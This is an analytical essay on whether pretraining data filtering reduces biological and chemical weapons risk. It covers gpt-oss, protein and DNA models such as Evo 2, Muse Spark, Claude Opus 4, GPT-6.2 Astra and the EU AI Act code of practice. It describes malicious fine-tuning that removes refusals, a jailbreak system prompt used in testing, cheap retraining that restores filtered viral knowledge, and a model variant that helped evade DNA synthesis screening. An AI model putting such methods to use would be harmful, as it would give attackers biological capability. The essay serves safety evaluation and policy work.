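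Wallace and colleagues tried to measure the effect of reducing the biology data by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same cuts. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models did about equally well in biology. The researchers conclude that filtering brought no easy gains in safety, and suggest that attackers might benefit little from extra pretraining on biology.

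This is weak evidence about the filter. The two models are not a matched pair, and the difference Wallace and colleagues describe is that OpenAI halved some biology datasets. If o4-mini's data had also gone through the CBRN filters, the comparison couldn't show what those filters did. The documents the filters removed may also have been much more dangerous than those OpenAI only used less of.

### METR's review and the successor models

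METR reviewed the method before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve METR's published account. OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It based its recommendations on an early draft and results from a fine-tuned o4-mini.

METR made 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent. OpenAI implemented eight by METR's count and nine by its own. In response to the urgent ones, OpenAI added training data on faulty procedures, reran ProtocolQA after fixing errors in the test, and reported how much of the improvement came from removing refusals. None of the urgent recommendations called for restoring the filtered documents, and the 14-day limit would have left little time to do so.

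METR considered one urgent recommendation only partly addressed because OpenAI did not publish clear criteria for rating a model high. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. ProtocolQA seemed especially important to METR because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but they cannot tell how close it came to the threshold without knowing what the threshold is.

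The threat model also left out a realistic way for a filtered model to regain knowledge. In METR's example, a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker with little money or expertise could then download a model that already has the missing biology knowledge.

In October 2025 OpenAI released two models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify text according to a written policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) applies the earlier worst-case finding to them because OpenAI had added no biological or cybersecurity data. This reasoning puts the distinction between eliciting a capability and adding one to practical use. It is also reasonable because an attacker could start from the original gpt-oss instead. A successor with extra biology training would need its own test.

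### Protein models trained without viruses

OpenAI had no matched unfiltered model and did not restore the filtered documents. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compared filtered models with matched unfiltered ones and restored the data they had removed. Their models learn from protein sequences instead of text, by filling in hidden parts of each sequence. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The strictest filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the dataset's entries in total.

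Removing all viral proteins from the training data weakened the models on viral proteins but had little effect on other proteins, and the gap on viral proteins between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. One test measured how well a model ranked the effects of mutations, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect ranking. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter but only by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

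Most of the lost performance on viruses came from the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The unfiltered models had predicted this family best. The filter made almost no difference to mutation predictions for the influenza family. A filter can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned, so a small gap between the filtered and unfiltered models may mean that the unfiltered model was also poor at the task.

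Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral sequences until they matched their unfiltered counterparts. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost 47 to 79 US dollars. Smaller models cost less to restore. Larger models learned faster but started further behind their unfiltered counterparts. The restored models became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than their gain on viral ones.

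By the rule about who needs the knowledge, this was adding a capability, since the researchers had to supply the viral sequences. A test in which they filtered out only some viral families supports that reading. The 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families, so it had not learned much about them from other viruses. The unfiltered model trained on 315 billion tokens, about 15 billion of them from viral proteins and their relatives if those were of average length. But the filtered model caught up after training on at most 1.4 billion tokens of viral sequences, probably because it had already learned a lot about proteins in general during pretraining.

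The team also tried fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which an attacker could do without any viral data. This raised the largest filtered model's correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model without this training. Most of the gain was a general improvement at the task, since the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead, compared with roughly 0.12 before. The 63% figure therefore doesn't show that most of the removed capability remained in the weights.

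The low price depends on the missing data being easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding and preparing the sequences, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant data is public. That cost could be much higher for documents about weapons. They also trained each model only once and used a single type of model, which is relatively weak on viruses. Their tests measured predictions about proteins, and nobody yet knows how such scores relate to actual danger.

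### What fine-tuning recovered in Evo 2

Evo 2, a DNA model whose unfiltered performance is unknown, is a less controlled case. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data to avoid spreading the ability to design dangerous human viruses. A study led by researchers at Scale AI and Princeton tested how much of that ability they could restore in the version with 7 billion parameters (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*).

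They first fine-tuned it on all but one of the virus species in a genus. After less than an hour of training on one chip, the model predicted the held-out species about as well as harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pretraining. When they held out a whole genus instead, much longer training lowered the prediction error by only about 20% in one family and made no significant difference in another.

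Species in the same genus are so similar that the fine-tuning data probably came close to containing the answer. If Evo 2 had retained detailed knowledge of the excluded viruses, its performance on the held-out genus would probably have improved more, much as held-out facts came back in Deeb and Roger's unlearned models. This pattern suggests that the filter did remove knowledge, but that an attacker could restore much of it with only a sample of the excluded data.

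About 29 hours of computing raised the correlation between Evo 2's predictions and the actual effects of mutations in human viruses from 0.034 to 0.164. This was close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model trained without a viral filter. But ESM-2 is a different kind of model, so its score can't be used to infer how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

Wei and colleagues got nearly the same result, 0.159, without changing Evo 2's weights. They used 5,600 measured mutations to train a probe, a simple statistical formula that turns the model's internal activity into a prediction. They take this as evidence that the knowledge was in the model despite the filter. That may be partly right, but the measured mutations were viral data that the testers supplied. A similar probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a text model not trained on DNA sequences, did about two thirds as well, so only the remaining third clearly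 depended on what Evo 2 had learned.

Evo 2's own contribution seems larger in predicting how deadly influenza strains are to mice. A probe trained on 37 examples reached a correlation of 0.46, 77% higher than the best result from Llama. Fine-tuning on influenza sequences improved that result by only about 5%.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans and, as another control, a second copy on viruses that infect bacteria, which the original filter had allowed. The first copy was better than the second at predicting 12 held-out human viruses, but the difference was not statistically significant.

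It also became slightly better than chance at identifying mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape antibodies, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The copy trained on bacterial viruses stayed at chance. EVEscape, an existing tool built for this task, scored 0.8, so an attacker would have done better to use it than to retrain Evo 2.

The restored abilities were modest in both studies. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, call a correlation of around 0.2 on mutations far too low for reliable malicious use. A model can remain below a sensible capability threshold even if its filter is easy to reverse, because the unfiltered model might have been below it too.

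### Matching the definition to the attacker's access

For open weights, testers should use the attacker-reachable score and try to restore the missing knowledge as well as remove refusals. Fine-tuning Maiwald and colleagues' largest filtered model to its counterfactual score took 80 dollars, so the as-trained score would have been a poor guide to what a user of the published weights could do. When the missing data is public and fine-tuning is this cheap, the counterfactual score is a good substitute for the attacker-reachable one.

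That equivalence does not automatically hold for large language models. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still performed worse than their unfiltered model after fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues price that fine-tuning at about 50 dollars, similar to the cost of fully restoring the largest protein model. A developer can check whether the equivalence holds for its own model by fine-tuning it on the documents it removed. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss had a large computing budget but did not include this step, so it is better evidence about an attacker without the filtered documents than about one who has them.

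Attackers may also need less and less skill. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how language models can help people remove safeguards from open biological models, and presents data filtering as a way to slow attackers down rather than stop them. A budget based on the assumption that a novice cannot fine-tune a model could therefore go out of date quickly.

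Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can do everything that someone who downloads an open model can. Thieves able to break into a frontier company may also have specialist data and more money than most downloaders, so tests for weight theft should probably assume a larger budget. Among these studies, the attacker OpenAI imagined is the closest match to such a thief. If the developer can't imitate the thief's data, the counterfactual score is a reasonable fallback for deciding on security, although a thief with better data could exceed it.

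If a company doesn't offer fine-tuning, customers of its closed service can't retrain the model, so the attacker-reachable score is close to the as-trained score, provided that testers give the model the same tools customers have. Search is the most important of these tools, because even a perfect filter removes a paper only from the training data, and the model may still find it on the web and explain it to a novice. The gpt-oss results suggest that a test without browsing can miss a large part of what a customer could get. The protein study did not include models that look up related sequences while they work, and Maiwald and colleagues expect that filtering may be less effective for such models.

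A company could block dangerous sources from search on its own service, much as OpenAI blocked websites that contained answers to some of its tests. Users could still paste in documents they had found elsewhere, and a very capable model might work out some missing facts from general biology.

Testers also need to know what a novice could do with an ordinary search engine, or they will credit the model with help that the web already provides. OpenAI's high threshold for biology partly accounts for this, because it counts only help beyond what the tools of 2021, including web search, offered. For a filtered model with a browser, the relevant capability is therefore how much better a novice does with the model and the web than with the web alone.

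## How developers have classified filtered models

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as gpt-oss and try to restore the knowledge its developer filtered out. With a closed model, outsiders depend on what the developer discloses about the filter and on which version it chooses to test. Meta and OpenAI have named pretraining filters among their safeguards, and there is weaker evidence that Anthropic filtered the data for Claude Opus 4. All three companies have nevertheless put models in a high-risk category or treated them as if they were in one.

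### Muse Spark's filter

Meta released Muse Spark, the closed model behind its Meta AI assistant, in April 2026. The model reliably refused requests about biological and chemical weapons, which *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) credits to pretraining data filtering, safety-focused post-training and guardrails around the product. Meta did not say in that announcement which documents the filter removed, or how many.

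Crediting a data filter with refusals is odd, because a model that has never seen a virology paper will tend to answer virology questions badly but must learn to decline them through other training. Meta may mean only that the three protections work together, and it gives no figure for the filter's contribution.

Meta's companion post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), lists data filtering among the protections Meta builds in "at every stage". Meta also writes that it evaluated Muse Spark before and after applying protections. If both statements were literally true, Meta would have needed a second Muse Spark, pretrained on unfiltered data.

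Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, distinguishes three versions: Muse Spark without product guardrails, a helpful-only version that had not gone through alignment training, and the finished Meta AI system. Alignment training normally comes after pretraining, so the helpful-only version almost certainly learned from the same filtered data as the released one. "Before protections" therefore seems to mean before alignment training and product guardrails, but after the filter.

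Meta used the released model for most of its biology tests and left out questions the model refused. Where refusals were too common, as on WMDP, Meta switched to the helpful-only version. That version still refused a fair number of the most sensitive requests because it contained "residual safety data that cannot be fully removed". Meta prevented most of these refusals with a jailbreak, a system prompt that gave the model a new safety policy with no refusals on chemical or biological topics. It then discarded the few refusals that remained.

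### What the scores suggest about the filter

Meta compared Muse Spark with other companies' models and with its own older open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick:

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 88.4% | 88.7% | 90.1% | 85.9% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 85.6% | 81.0% | 85.6% | 77.1% |
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 54.4% | 51.9% | 48.0% | 41.2% |
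| Virology troubleshooting | 49.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% | 26.1% |
| Work with human pathogens | 55.7% | 63.0% | 64.3% | 44.9% |

The filter can't have lowered Muse Spark's score on WMDP's biology questions by much. Muse Spark scored 88.4%, so the filter lowered its score by at most 11.6 points. After the usual correction for guessing, Muse Spark had at least 85% of the advantage over chance that an unfiltered version could have had. The lighter filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested removed half of their model's advantage over chance on their shortened version of the test.

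This doesn't mean that Meta's filter failed, because a narrow filter might remove only more dangerous material that WMDP doesn't cover.

Muse Spark did better than GPT-5.4 and Gemini on general molecular biology but 7 to 9 points worse on practical questions about the human pathogens that worry biosecurity experts most. A well-targeted biology filter would produce this pattern. But the pathogen test has only 100 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about 5 points, and the models may have refused different questions. The other two companies may also have filtered their data. The gap is a reason to look for an effect of the filter, but it isn't enough to estimate the size of that effect.

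For its risk rating, Meta gave most weight to tests it developed with the AI company Faculty. These tests cover the bottlenecks in a chemical or biological attack. Experts wrote a scoring guide for each task. Meta called a model "possibly enabling" on a task if its answers earned an average of at least 50% of the available points, and "likely enabling" if they earned at least 70%.

| Type of task | Muse Spark, helpful-only | Best open-weight model tested |
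|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

The table counts the tasks on which each model was at least possibly enabling. (Meta's text gives 53% for Muse Spark on biological threats, but its chart shows 8 of 16, or 50%.) The scores may overstate the practical danger, because Meta left the experts' lists of critical failures out of the scoring after the experts disagreed about which failures were critical. An answer could therefore earn half the points and still contain a mistake that would ruin the attempt.

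Meta ran the bottleneck tests without web search or other tools, so Muse Spark had to rely on what it had learned in training. A pretraining filter should have its greatest effect here, yet the model was still at least possibly enabling on half of the biological tasks. Meta expects it to do significantly better with tools. The open-weight model scored similarly, which would be good evidence that the filter made little difference if that model's data were known to be unfiltered. However, Meta does not name the model.

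### Meta's "high risk" rating

Meta rates a model "high risk" if deploying it could substantially contribute to one of the threat scenarios in its framework. Meta could not rule this out for Muse Spark without mitigations, so it rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological threats. It then added refusals, long-term monitoring of users and measures to deter persistent misuse, and concluded that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower".

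As evidence, Meta reports that the finished system refused 98% of harmful prompts in BioTIER and at least 92.6% under each of five standard attacks. These rates are well above the example figures of 80% and 40% in Meta's framework.

How the assessment treated the filter probably made no difference to Muse Spark's rating, because the model reached the threshold with the filter's effect included. An unfiltered version would normally have scored at least as high, and so would the model if an attacker stripped its refusals. All three definitions of pre-mitigation capability therefore lead to the same rating, although the margin above the threshold might differ.

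Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that attackers would not have the weights. That assumption is reasonable for customers of a closed service, but it ignores people who might steal the weights. If Muse Spark had scored just below the threshold, this omission could have mattered a great deal, because Meta's rating also determines its security measures.

Three months later, Meta explained its terms more fully in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The report defines the high-risk threshold by capability alone and describes reaching it as a "pre-mitigation finding", based on tests without mitigations. It uses "unmitigated" for Muse Spark 1.1 without system-level guardrails, and "Muse Spark 1.1 Helpful" for a separate version that has had no refusal training.

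The "unmitigated" model therefore still refuses some requests. In one jailbreak test, attacks on it succeeded only 0.5% of the time. Meta uses the helpful-only version where refusals might hide a capability, so the label need not distort the capability scores. But "unmitigated" isn't meant literally, so the label isn't evidence that Meta undid every earlier safety decision, including those about data.

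Muse Spark 1.1 kept its predecessor's high-risk rating for chemical and biological threats. Its score on the human-pathogen test rose from 55.7% to 61.9%. That increase could be due to chance, but it gives little reason to think that any weakness the filter caused was lasting. Meta also could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity, where the model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had risen from 65.4% to 92.9%.

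### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's rules require tighter security and stronger protection against misuse for models above a threshold called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). According to a comment in an online discussion of data filtering, Anthropic removed some CBRN material from Claude Opus 4's training data to keep the model below that threshold, but the model did not end up conclusively below it. A comment is much weaker evidence of a company's intentions than a technical report would be. Anthropic did, however, release Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

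If the comment is right, Anthropic was prepared to let filtering determine which rules applied to a model. That plan makes sense only if Anthropic rates the model it actually trained, because filtering would not change a rating based on what the model could have done without filtering. This fits the wording of Anthropic's policy, under which testers remove safety mechanisms that could obscure a capability.

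Filtering also limited Anthropic's options once the tests proved inconclusive. Anthropic could still add classifiers and tighten security, but to filter more of the data it would have had to pretrain the model again.

### Why Anthropic judged filtering a poor fit

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic (and is not the Wei who tested Evo 2), later explained on X why the company chose not to rely on filtering to reduce chemical and biological weapons risks. He acknowledged filtering's main advantage, that jailbreaks and stolen weights matter much less if a model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

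Anthropic found that removing only information directly related to such weapons had a relatively small effect on what models could do. Removing more gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved the results, but that success would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic apparently tried to filter what models find this way too, but this did not give it enough assurance.

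Instead of filtering, Wei preferred Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company can update when someone discovers a new jailbreak and adapt to other threats. He thought filtering might still suit subjects with little legitimate use outside the danger itself, such as research papers on how to control AI systems.

His account affects how pre-mitigation capability should be defined. If a narrow filter barely weakens the model, the as-trained and counterfactual scores are close, and it seldom matters which one a company uses. A broad filter could produce a large gap between them, but the unfiltered model would then also be better at ordinary biology and chemistry. That would make it harder for the company to attribute the gap to a safeguard against weapons, and the counterfactual score would describe a noticeably different product.

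Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but wanted more evidence before drawing conclusions from it. Speaking for himself, he asked:

- how much dangerous capability Anthropic's filters had removed compared with an unfiltered baseline, and how much neighbouring knowledge had gone with it;
- whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned words or a filter with several stages;
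- whether it had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or tried to repair the damage with further training on safe data;
- whether it had tested textbook knowledge or the ability to carry out realistic tasks;
- whether it had run these experiments at all, or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

These questions are reasonable because the answers could change the conclusion. O'Brien's team's filter had removed much of the dangerous knowledge, and he said that replacing the deleted documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the harm to other knowledge. Wei's "relatively small effects" might therefore be due to a crude filter rather than a limit on filtering in general.

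But O'Brien's evidence came from small models, and a frontier model may be able to infer some of the knowledge that was filtered out. He accepted that simple filters would probably struggle to remove dangerous knowledge precisely, and said that a lack of computing power had held back research on filtering at larger scales. Anthropic could answer several of his questions by publishing results it already has.

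The more serious objection to filtering a closed model is that the model can use web search to look up what the filter removed. To prevent this, the developer would need to train the model not to use such information, or monitor how people use the model. Another participant in the discussion argued that if those measures work, the filter is unnecessary.

This goes slightly too far, because the company's monitoring doesn't cover stolen weights. A thief can connect the stolen model to the web, but the model would still lack the filtered material that is hard to find online. The strength of that protection depends on how much of the deleted text was public, and Wei gave no figures on this.

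O'Brien also suggested a way to keep filtered models useful to scientists. A company could pretrain one model on filtered data and make two versions of it. Nearly all users would get a version with limited dual-use knowledge, while registered specialists, such as biologists, would get one that the company had trained further on the deleted documents.

Testing the specialist version with its refusals removed would also give the company a rough and probably low estimate of the counterfactual score. The company could then rate the two versions separately and apply the heavier security duties to the specialist version, a real model that someone could steal.

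### OpenAI's closed models

OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, a closed model, for gpt-oss. It is less clear how OpenAI has filtered the data for its later closed models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks" and safety classifiers that reduce harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. The description is broad enough to include a CBRN filter, but OpenAI does not name one there.

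OpenAI treats GPT-5.4 Thinking, like its predecessor GPT-5.2 Thinking, as having high capability in biology and chemistry. The test results alone would not have been enough to decide this classification, because GPT-5.4 easily beat the median expert on virology troubleshooting but fell short of the experts' combined score of 54% on finding errors in published laboratory procedures.

Another test covered practical knowledge that scientists seldom write down. GPT-5.4 scored above the experts' combined 80% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, and below it otherwise. OpenAI reported both figures to avoid underestimating what the model could do.

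This is a sensible correction for refusals, but it does not account for a data filter. A filtered model that answers incorrectly instead of refusing gets no credit, so OpenAI's higher figure still includes the effect of any filter.

OpenAI tends to carry a rating forward from one model to the next, which reduces the filter's influence on classification. Once OpenAI has treated one model as high, a slightly lower score on the next is unlikely to change the rating. A filter would have to weaken the new model enough for OpenAI to be confident that the danger was gone. Caution at both companies has a similar effect. Meta also rated Muse Spark high because it could not rule out the danger.

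### SecureBio's tests "without safeguards"

OpenAI also lets outside specialists test some of its models before release. One is SecureBio, which also took part in the tests of gpt-oss. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of OpenAI's flagship model, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. One variant had its system-level biology classifiers switched off. Another, which OpenAI never released, was "railfree", meaning it had no biological safeguards in either the model or the system around it.

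All the variants came from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, and differed in how OpenAI had configured the safeguards. If OpenAI had filtered CBRN material out of GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining data, every variant would have had the same gaps, so "without safeguards" doesn't mean without data filtering. SecureBio's definition for an earlier model supports this reading. A footnote in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* equates "railfree" with "helpful-only" and describes such models as having no system-level guardrails and showing no learned refusals.

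The word "filter" can also mislead here. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had disabled "biological content filtering" on the API. That filter screened people's use of the model, not its pretraining data, and OpenAI can turn it off quickly.

Meta's and OpenAI's labels compare as follows. In every row, a pretraining filter would still be having its effect.

| Version | System-level guardrails or classifiers | Refusals learned in training |
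|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, helpful-only | Off | Mostly absent |
| Muse Spark 1.1, "unmitigated" | Off | Present |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, classifiers off | Off | Present, but initially rare on one test |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, railfree | Off | Absent |

GPT-6.2 Astra still had extensive knowledge of virology, whatever OpenAI removed from the data. With its classifiers off, it scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The four variants that SecureBio plotted scored close together, between about 59% and 62%, because SecureBio left refused questions out of these scores. This removes most of the effect of safeguards that only make a model refuse. A data filter would have lowered all four scores together, so comparing the variants can't show whether there was one.

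Another test suggests that a capable model might get round gaps in its knowledge by building tools. SecureBio asked the railfree variant to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them. The rebuilt tools reached 77.9% to 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the task. A model that can do this may not need to have learned a specialised skill in pretraining if a paper describes a tool for the job. This gives some support to Wei's argument about models that do their own research, although rebuilding a published tool is far from making a weapon.

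SecureBio's most important finding was that, with the classifiers off, the first GPT-6.2 Astra variant refused only 2.1% of requests for help getting DNA sequences past the screening that commercial suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Earlier OpenAI models, also tested with the classifiers off, had refused every such request. After SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November.

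OpenAI could fix this problem in the weeks before release because it concerned the model's behaviour. By then it would have been too late to fix a pretraining filter that had missed important virology papers, so outside testing of a filter would be most useful much earlier, using small models or the filter itself.

SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that the organisation gave frontier developers lists of dangerous biological topics to use in filtering their pretraining data. That doesn't mean OpenAI used those lists for GPT-6.2 Astra. But an evaluator that has helped design a filter is well placed to ask which topics the developer removed and to write test questions about them.

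A developer may also change its pretraining data for safety reasons unrelated to weapons. OpenAI attributes part of the improved alignment of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, to the composition of its pretraining data. A helpful-only copy would have learned from the same data. If "without safeguards" covered every safety decision in training, OpenAI would have to undo that data choice too, even to test biological knowledge. SecureBio's narrower phrase, "biological safeguards", avoids this problem, but a developer would still need to state whether the phrase includes a biological data filter.

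## How laws, codes and government guidance treat data filtering

When a developer reports that it tested a model without safeguards, it mostly uses its own definition of a safeguard. A law could impose a common definition, and the EU comes closest to doing so, because its code of practice lists training-data filtering as a mitigation and has rules on which model versions evaluators should get. The American state laws largely leave both matters to the developer.

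### Which models the EU's extra rules cover

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly the most advanced models on the European market. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic).

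Filtering hardly affects the amount of computation used in training. A developer that replaces the documents it deletes, as O'Brien and colleagues did, uses the same amount. One that deletes 5% of its data without replacing it might use 5% less, which would matter only for a model almost exactly at a compute threshold.

The Commission itself can also designate a model. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, include "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens". The Commission could consider data filtering under "quality", though the example suggests the drafters were thinking mainly of quantity.

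A filter is unlikely to take a frontier model out of the class in any other way. The European Commission's *Recital 111* ties systemic risk to "particularly high capabilities", and the Act compares a model with the most advanced models in general. A model that knew little virology but led in mathematics and programming would still qualify. A provider (the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the market) may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission does not regard mitigations as suitable grounds for an exemption. The provider could instead present the missing virology as a lack of capability, but that argument would probably fail too if the model was otherwise at the frontier.

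### Filtering in the EU's code of practice

Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they do so by following the *Safety & Security Chapter* of a code of practice that independent experts drafted at the European Commission's request. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary. It is much more specific than the Act.

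"Filtering and cleaning training data" is the first example in the chapter's list of mitigations. The chapter illustrates it with data that might give a model undesirable propensities, such as a habit of misdescribing its own reasoning. It lists propensities (tendencies to behave in some way) and capabilities (such as knowledge of virology) as separate sources of risk. A provider could therefore argue that only filters against undesirable propensities count as mitigations.

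This reading is weak because the propensity case is only an example. One of the chapter's opening recitals also encourages methods of "mitigating biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", which fairly describes the aim of a virology filter.

If filtering is a mitigation, it has to meet the chapter's standard, which requires mitigations to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the provider releases the model. For open weights, a filter as easy to reverse as the one in the protein-model experiment would be hard to justify as the main protection. The provider must also describe every mitigation and its limitations in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

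It is less clear whether the provider may count the filter's effect when it compares the model with a threshold. Providers define their own risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities and describe the mitigations each tier would require. They assess a model's risks and, if they find them unacceptable, add mitigations and repeat the assessment. A filtered model may fall below a tier at the first assessment, in which case the provider doesn't have to apply the mitigations its own framework sets for that tier.

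But the provider must leave a safety margin that allows for errors in testing and for mitigations that people circumvent or deactivate. The more the decision to accept the risk depends on a mitigation, the more deeply the provider's evaluations must examine it. If a model passes only because a filter removed virology data, the decision depends heavily on the filter, so the provider should find out whether the filter worked as planned and how much of the lost capability fine-tuning restores. Small matched models would be good evidence of whether the filter worked, although the chapter does not call for them.

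### What providers must elicit

The European Commission's chapter requires providers to use state-of-the-art elicitation and suggests fine-tuning as one technique. Providers must at least match the skill of the misusers in their own risk scenarios and give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. This is close to the attacker-reachable definition of capability, with the scenario setting the attacker's budget. Because providers write the scenarios, they have considerable influence over the result.

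The chapter's glossary defines elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" what a model can do, in order to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". If a likely attacker can download the papers deleted from a model's training data and train the model on them, the restored knowledge seems to fall within that range. A provider might refuse to fine-tune the filtered model on those papers, arguing that this would add a capability rather than elicit one, but the glossary's definition supports a broader view of elicitation.

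This argument is strongest for open weights, but it also applies to stolen ones. The glossary describes a standard outside attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Providers use this description to decide how well to protect the weights. They could also start from it when testing what thieves would do with the weights, though thieves who had spent the full €1 million on the break-in would need more money for retraining.

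### "Fewest safety mitigations" when every version is filtered

Under the same chapter, evaluation teams should have access, as appropriate, to the model version or versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only version "if it exists". After release, the provider must also give some independent evaluators free access to the version on the market that is most capable with regard to the risk in question, and to the corresponding version with the fewest mitigations against that risk.

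The simplest reading is that the provider chooses the version with the fewest mitigations from those it already has. Suppose the public model has a data filter, refusals and classifiers, and the helpful-only copy has only the filter. The helpful-only copy has the fewest mitigations, even though it still has one. The words "if it exists" support this reading, because a provider that need not have even a helpful-only version is unlikely to be required to pretrain an unfiltered model.

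The rule's wording does not support a stricter reading that would require an unfiltered counterpart to a filtered model. On that reading, the rule is meant to show evaluators what the model could do without the mitigations. A filtered copy cannot show them that, and the chapter itself counts filtering as a mitigation. But the rule refers to versions of a model, and the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model. An unfiltered counterpart needs its own pretraining run, which makes it a different model.

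What evaluators can learn under the simpler reading depends on what the provider happens to have made:

| What the provider has | Version with the fewest mitigations | Can evaluators test the capability that the data safeguard removed? |
|---|---|---|
| Only filtered versions | The helpful-only copy | No, unless they retrain it |
| A specialist version on the market, trained further on the deleted documents | A helpful-only copy of the specialist version | Partly |
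| An unlearned model and a copy saved before unlearning | The saved copy, with refusals removed | Yes |
| A network with a removable virology module | The complete network, with refusals removed | Mostly |
| A filtered model, plus small matched models used for research | The helpful-only copy of the filtered model | No, but the small models give an estimate |

Counting mitigations can also mislead. A specialist version with refusals and classifiers may have more mitigations than a filtered helpful-only copy, but also much more knowledge of virology. The rule for testing after release mostly avoids this problem because it starts from the most capable version on the market, while the rule for testing before release does not start there.

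In its Model Report, the provider must compare the risks with mitigations in place against the risks "with the model fully elicited". If both sets of risks are measured on filtered versions of the model, the comparison will show the effect of refusals and classifiers but not of the filter. Fine-tuning on the deleted documents would make some of the filter's effect visible. The provider must also describe the model's training data and all its mitigations in the report, so the AI Office should at least learn that the filter exists.

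### Lighter duties for safer models

The chapter relaxes several duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that the provider has already assessed and found acceptable. The provider doesn't have to appoint external evaluators for such a model or offer free access after release. The provider judges this separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

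A filter helps a model qualify but is not enough, because the new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from minor differences, on benchmarks of general capability as well as on benchmarks specific to the risk. A new model that is worse than last year's at virology because of a filter, but far better at mathematics and programming, does not qualify. A filtered model with about the same general ability as its predecessor could. METR's template for smaller developers has a similar limit on general capability.

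A model also doesn't qualify if its mitigations differ from the reference model's in a way that could foreseeably increase the risk. A company that filtered the training data for one model but not for the next would therefore have to consider that change, even if the two models got the same benchmark scores.

The European Commission's chapter also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. It doesn't specify whether this means all capabilities or only those relevant to a particular risk. If a provider could compare only biological capabilities, a filtered frontier model might be exempt because an open-weight model was more capable in virology. This is conceivable, since an open-weight model did slightly better than Muse Spark on the biological tasks in Meta's bottleneck tests.

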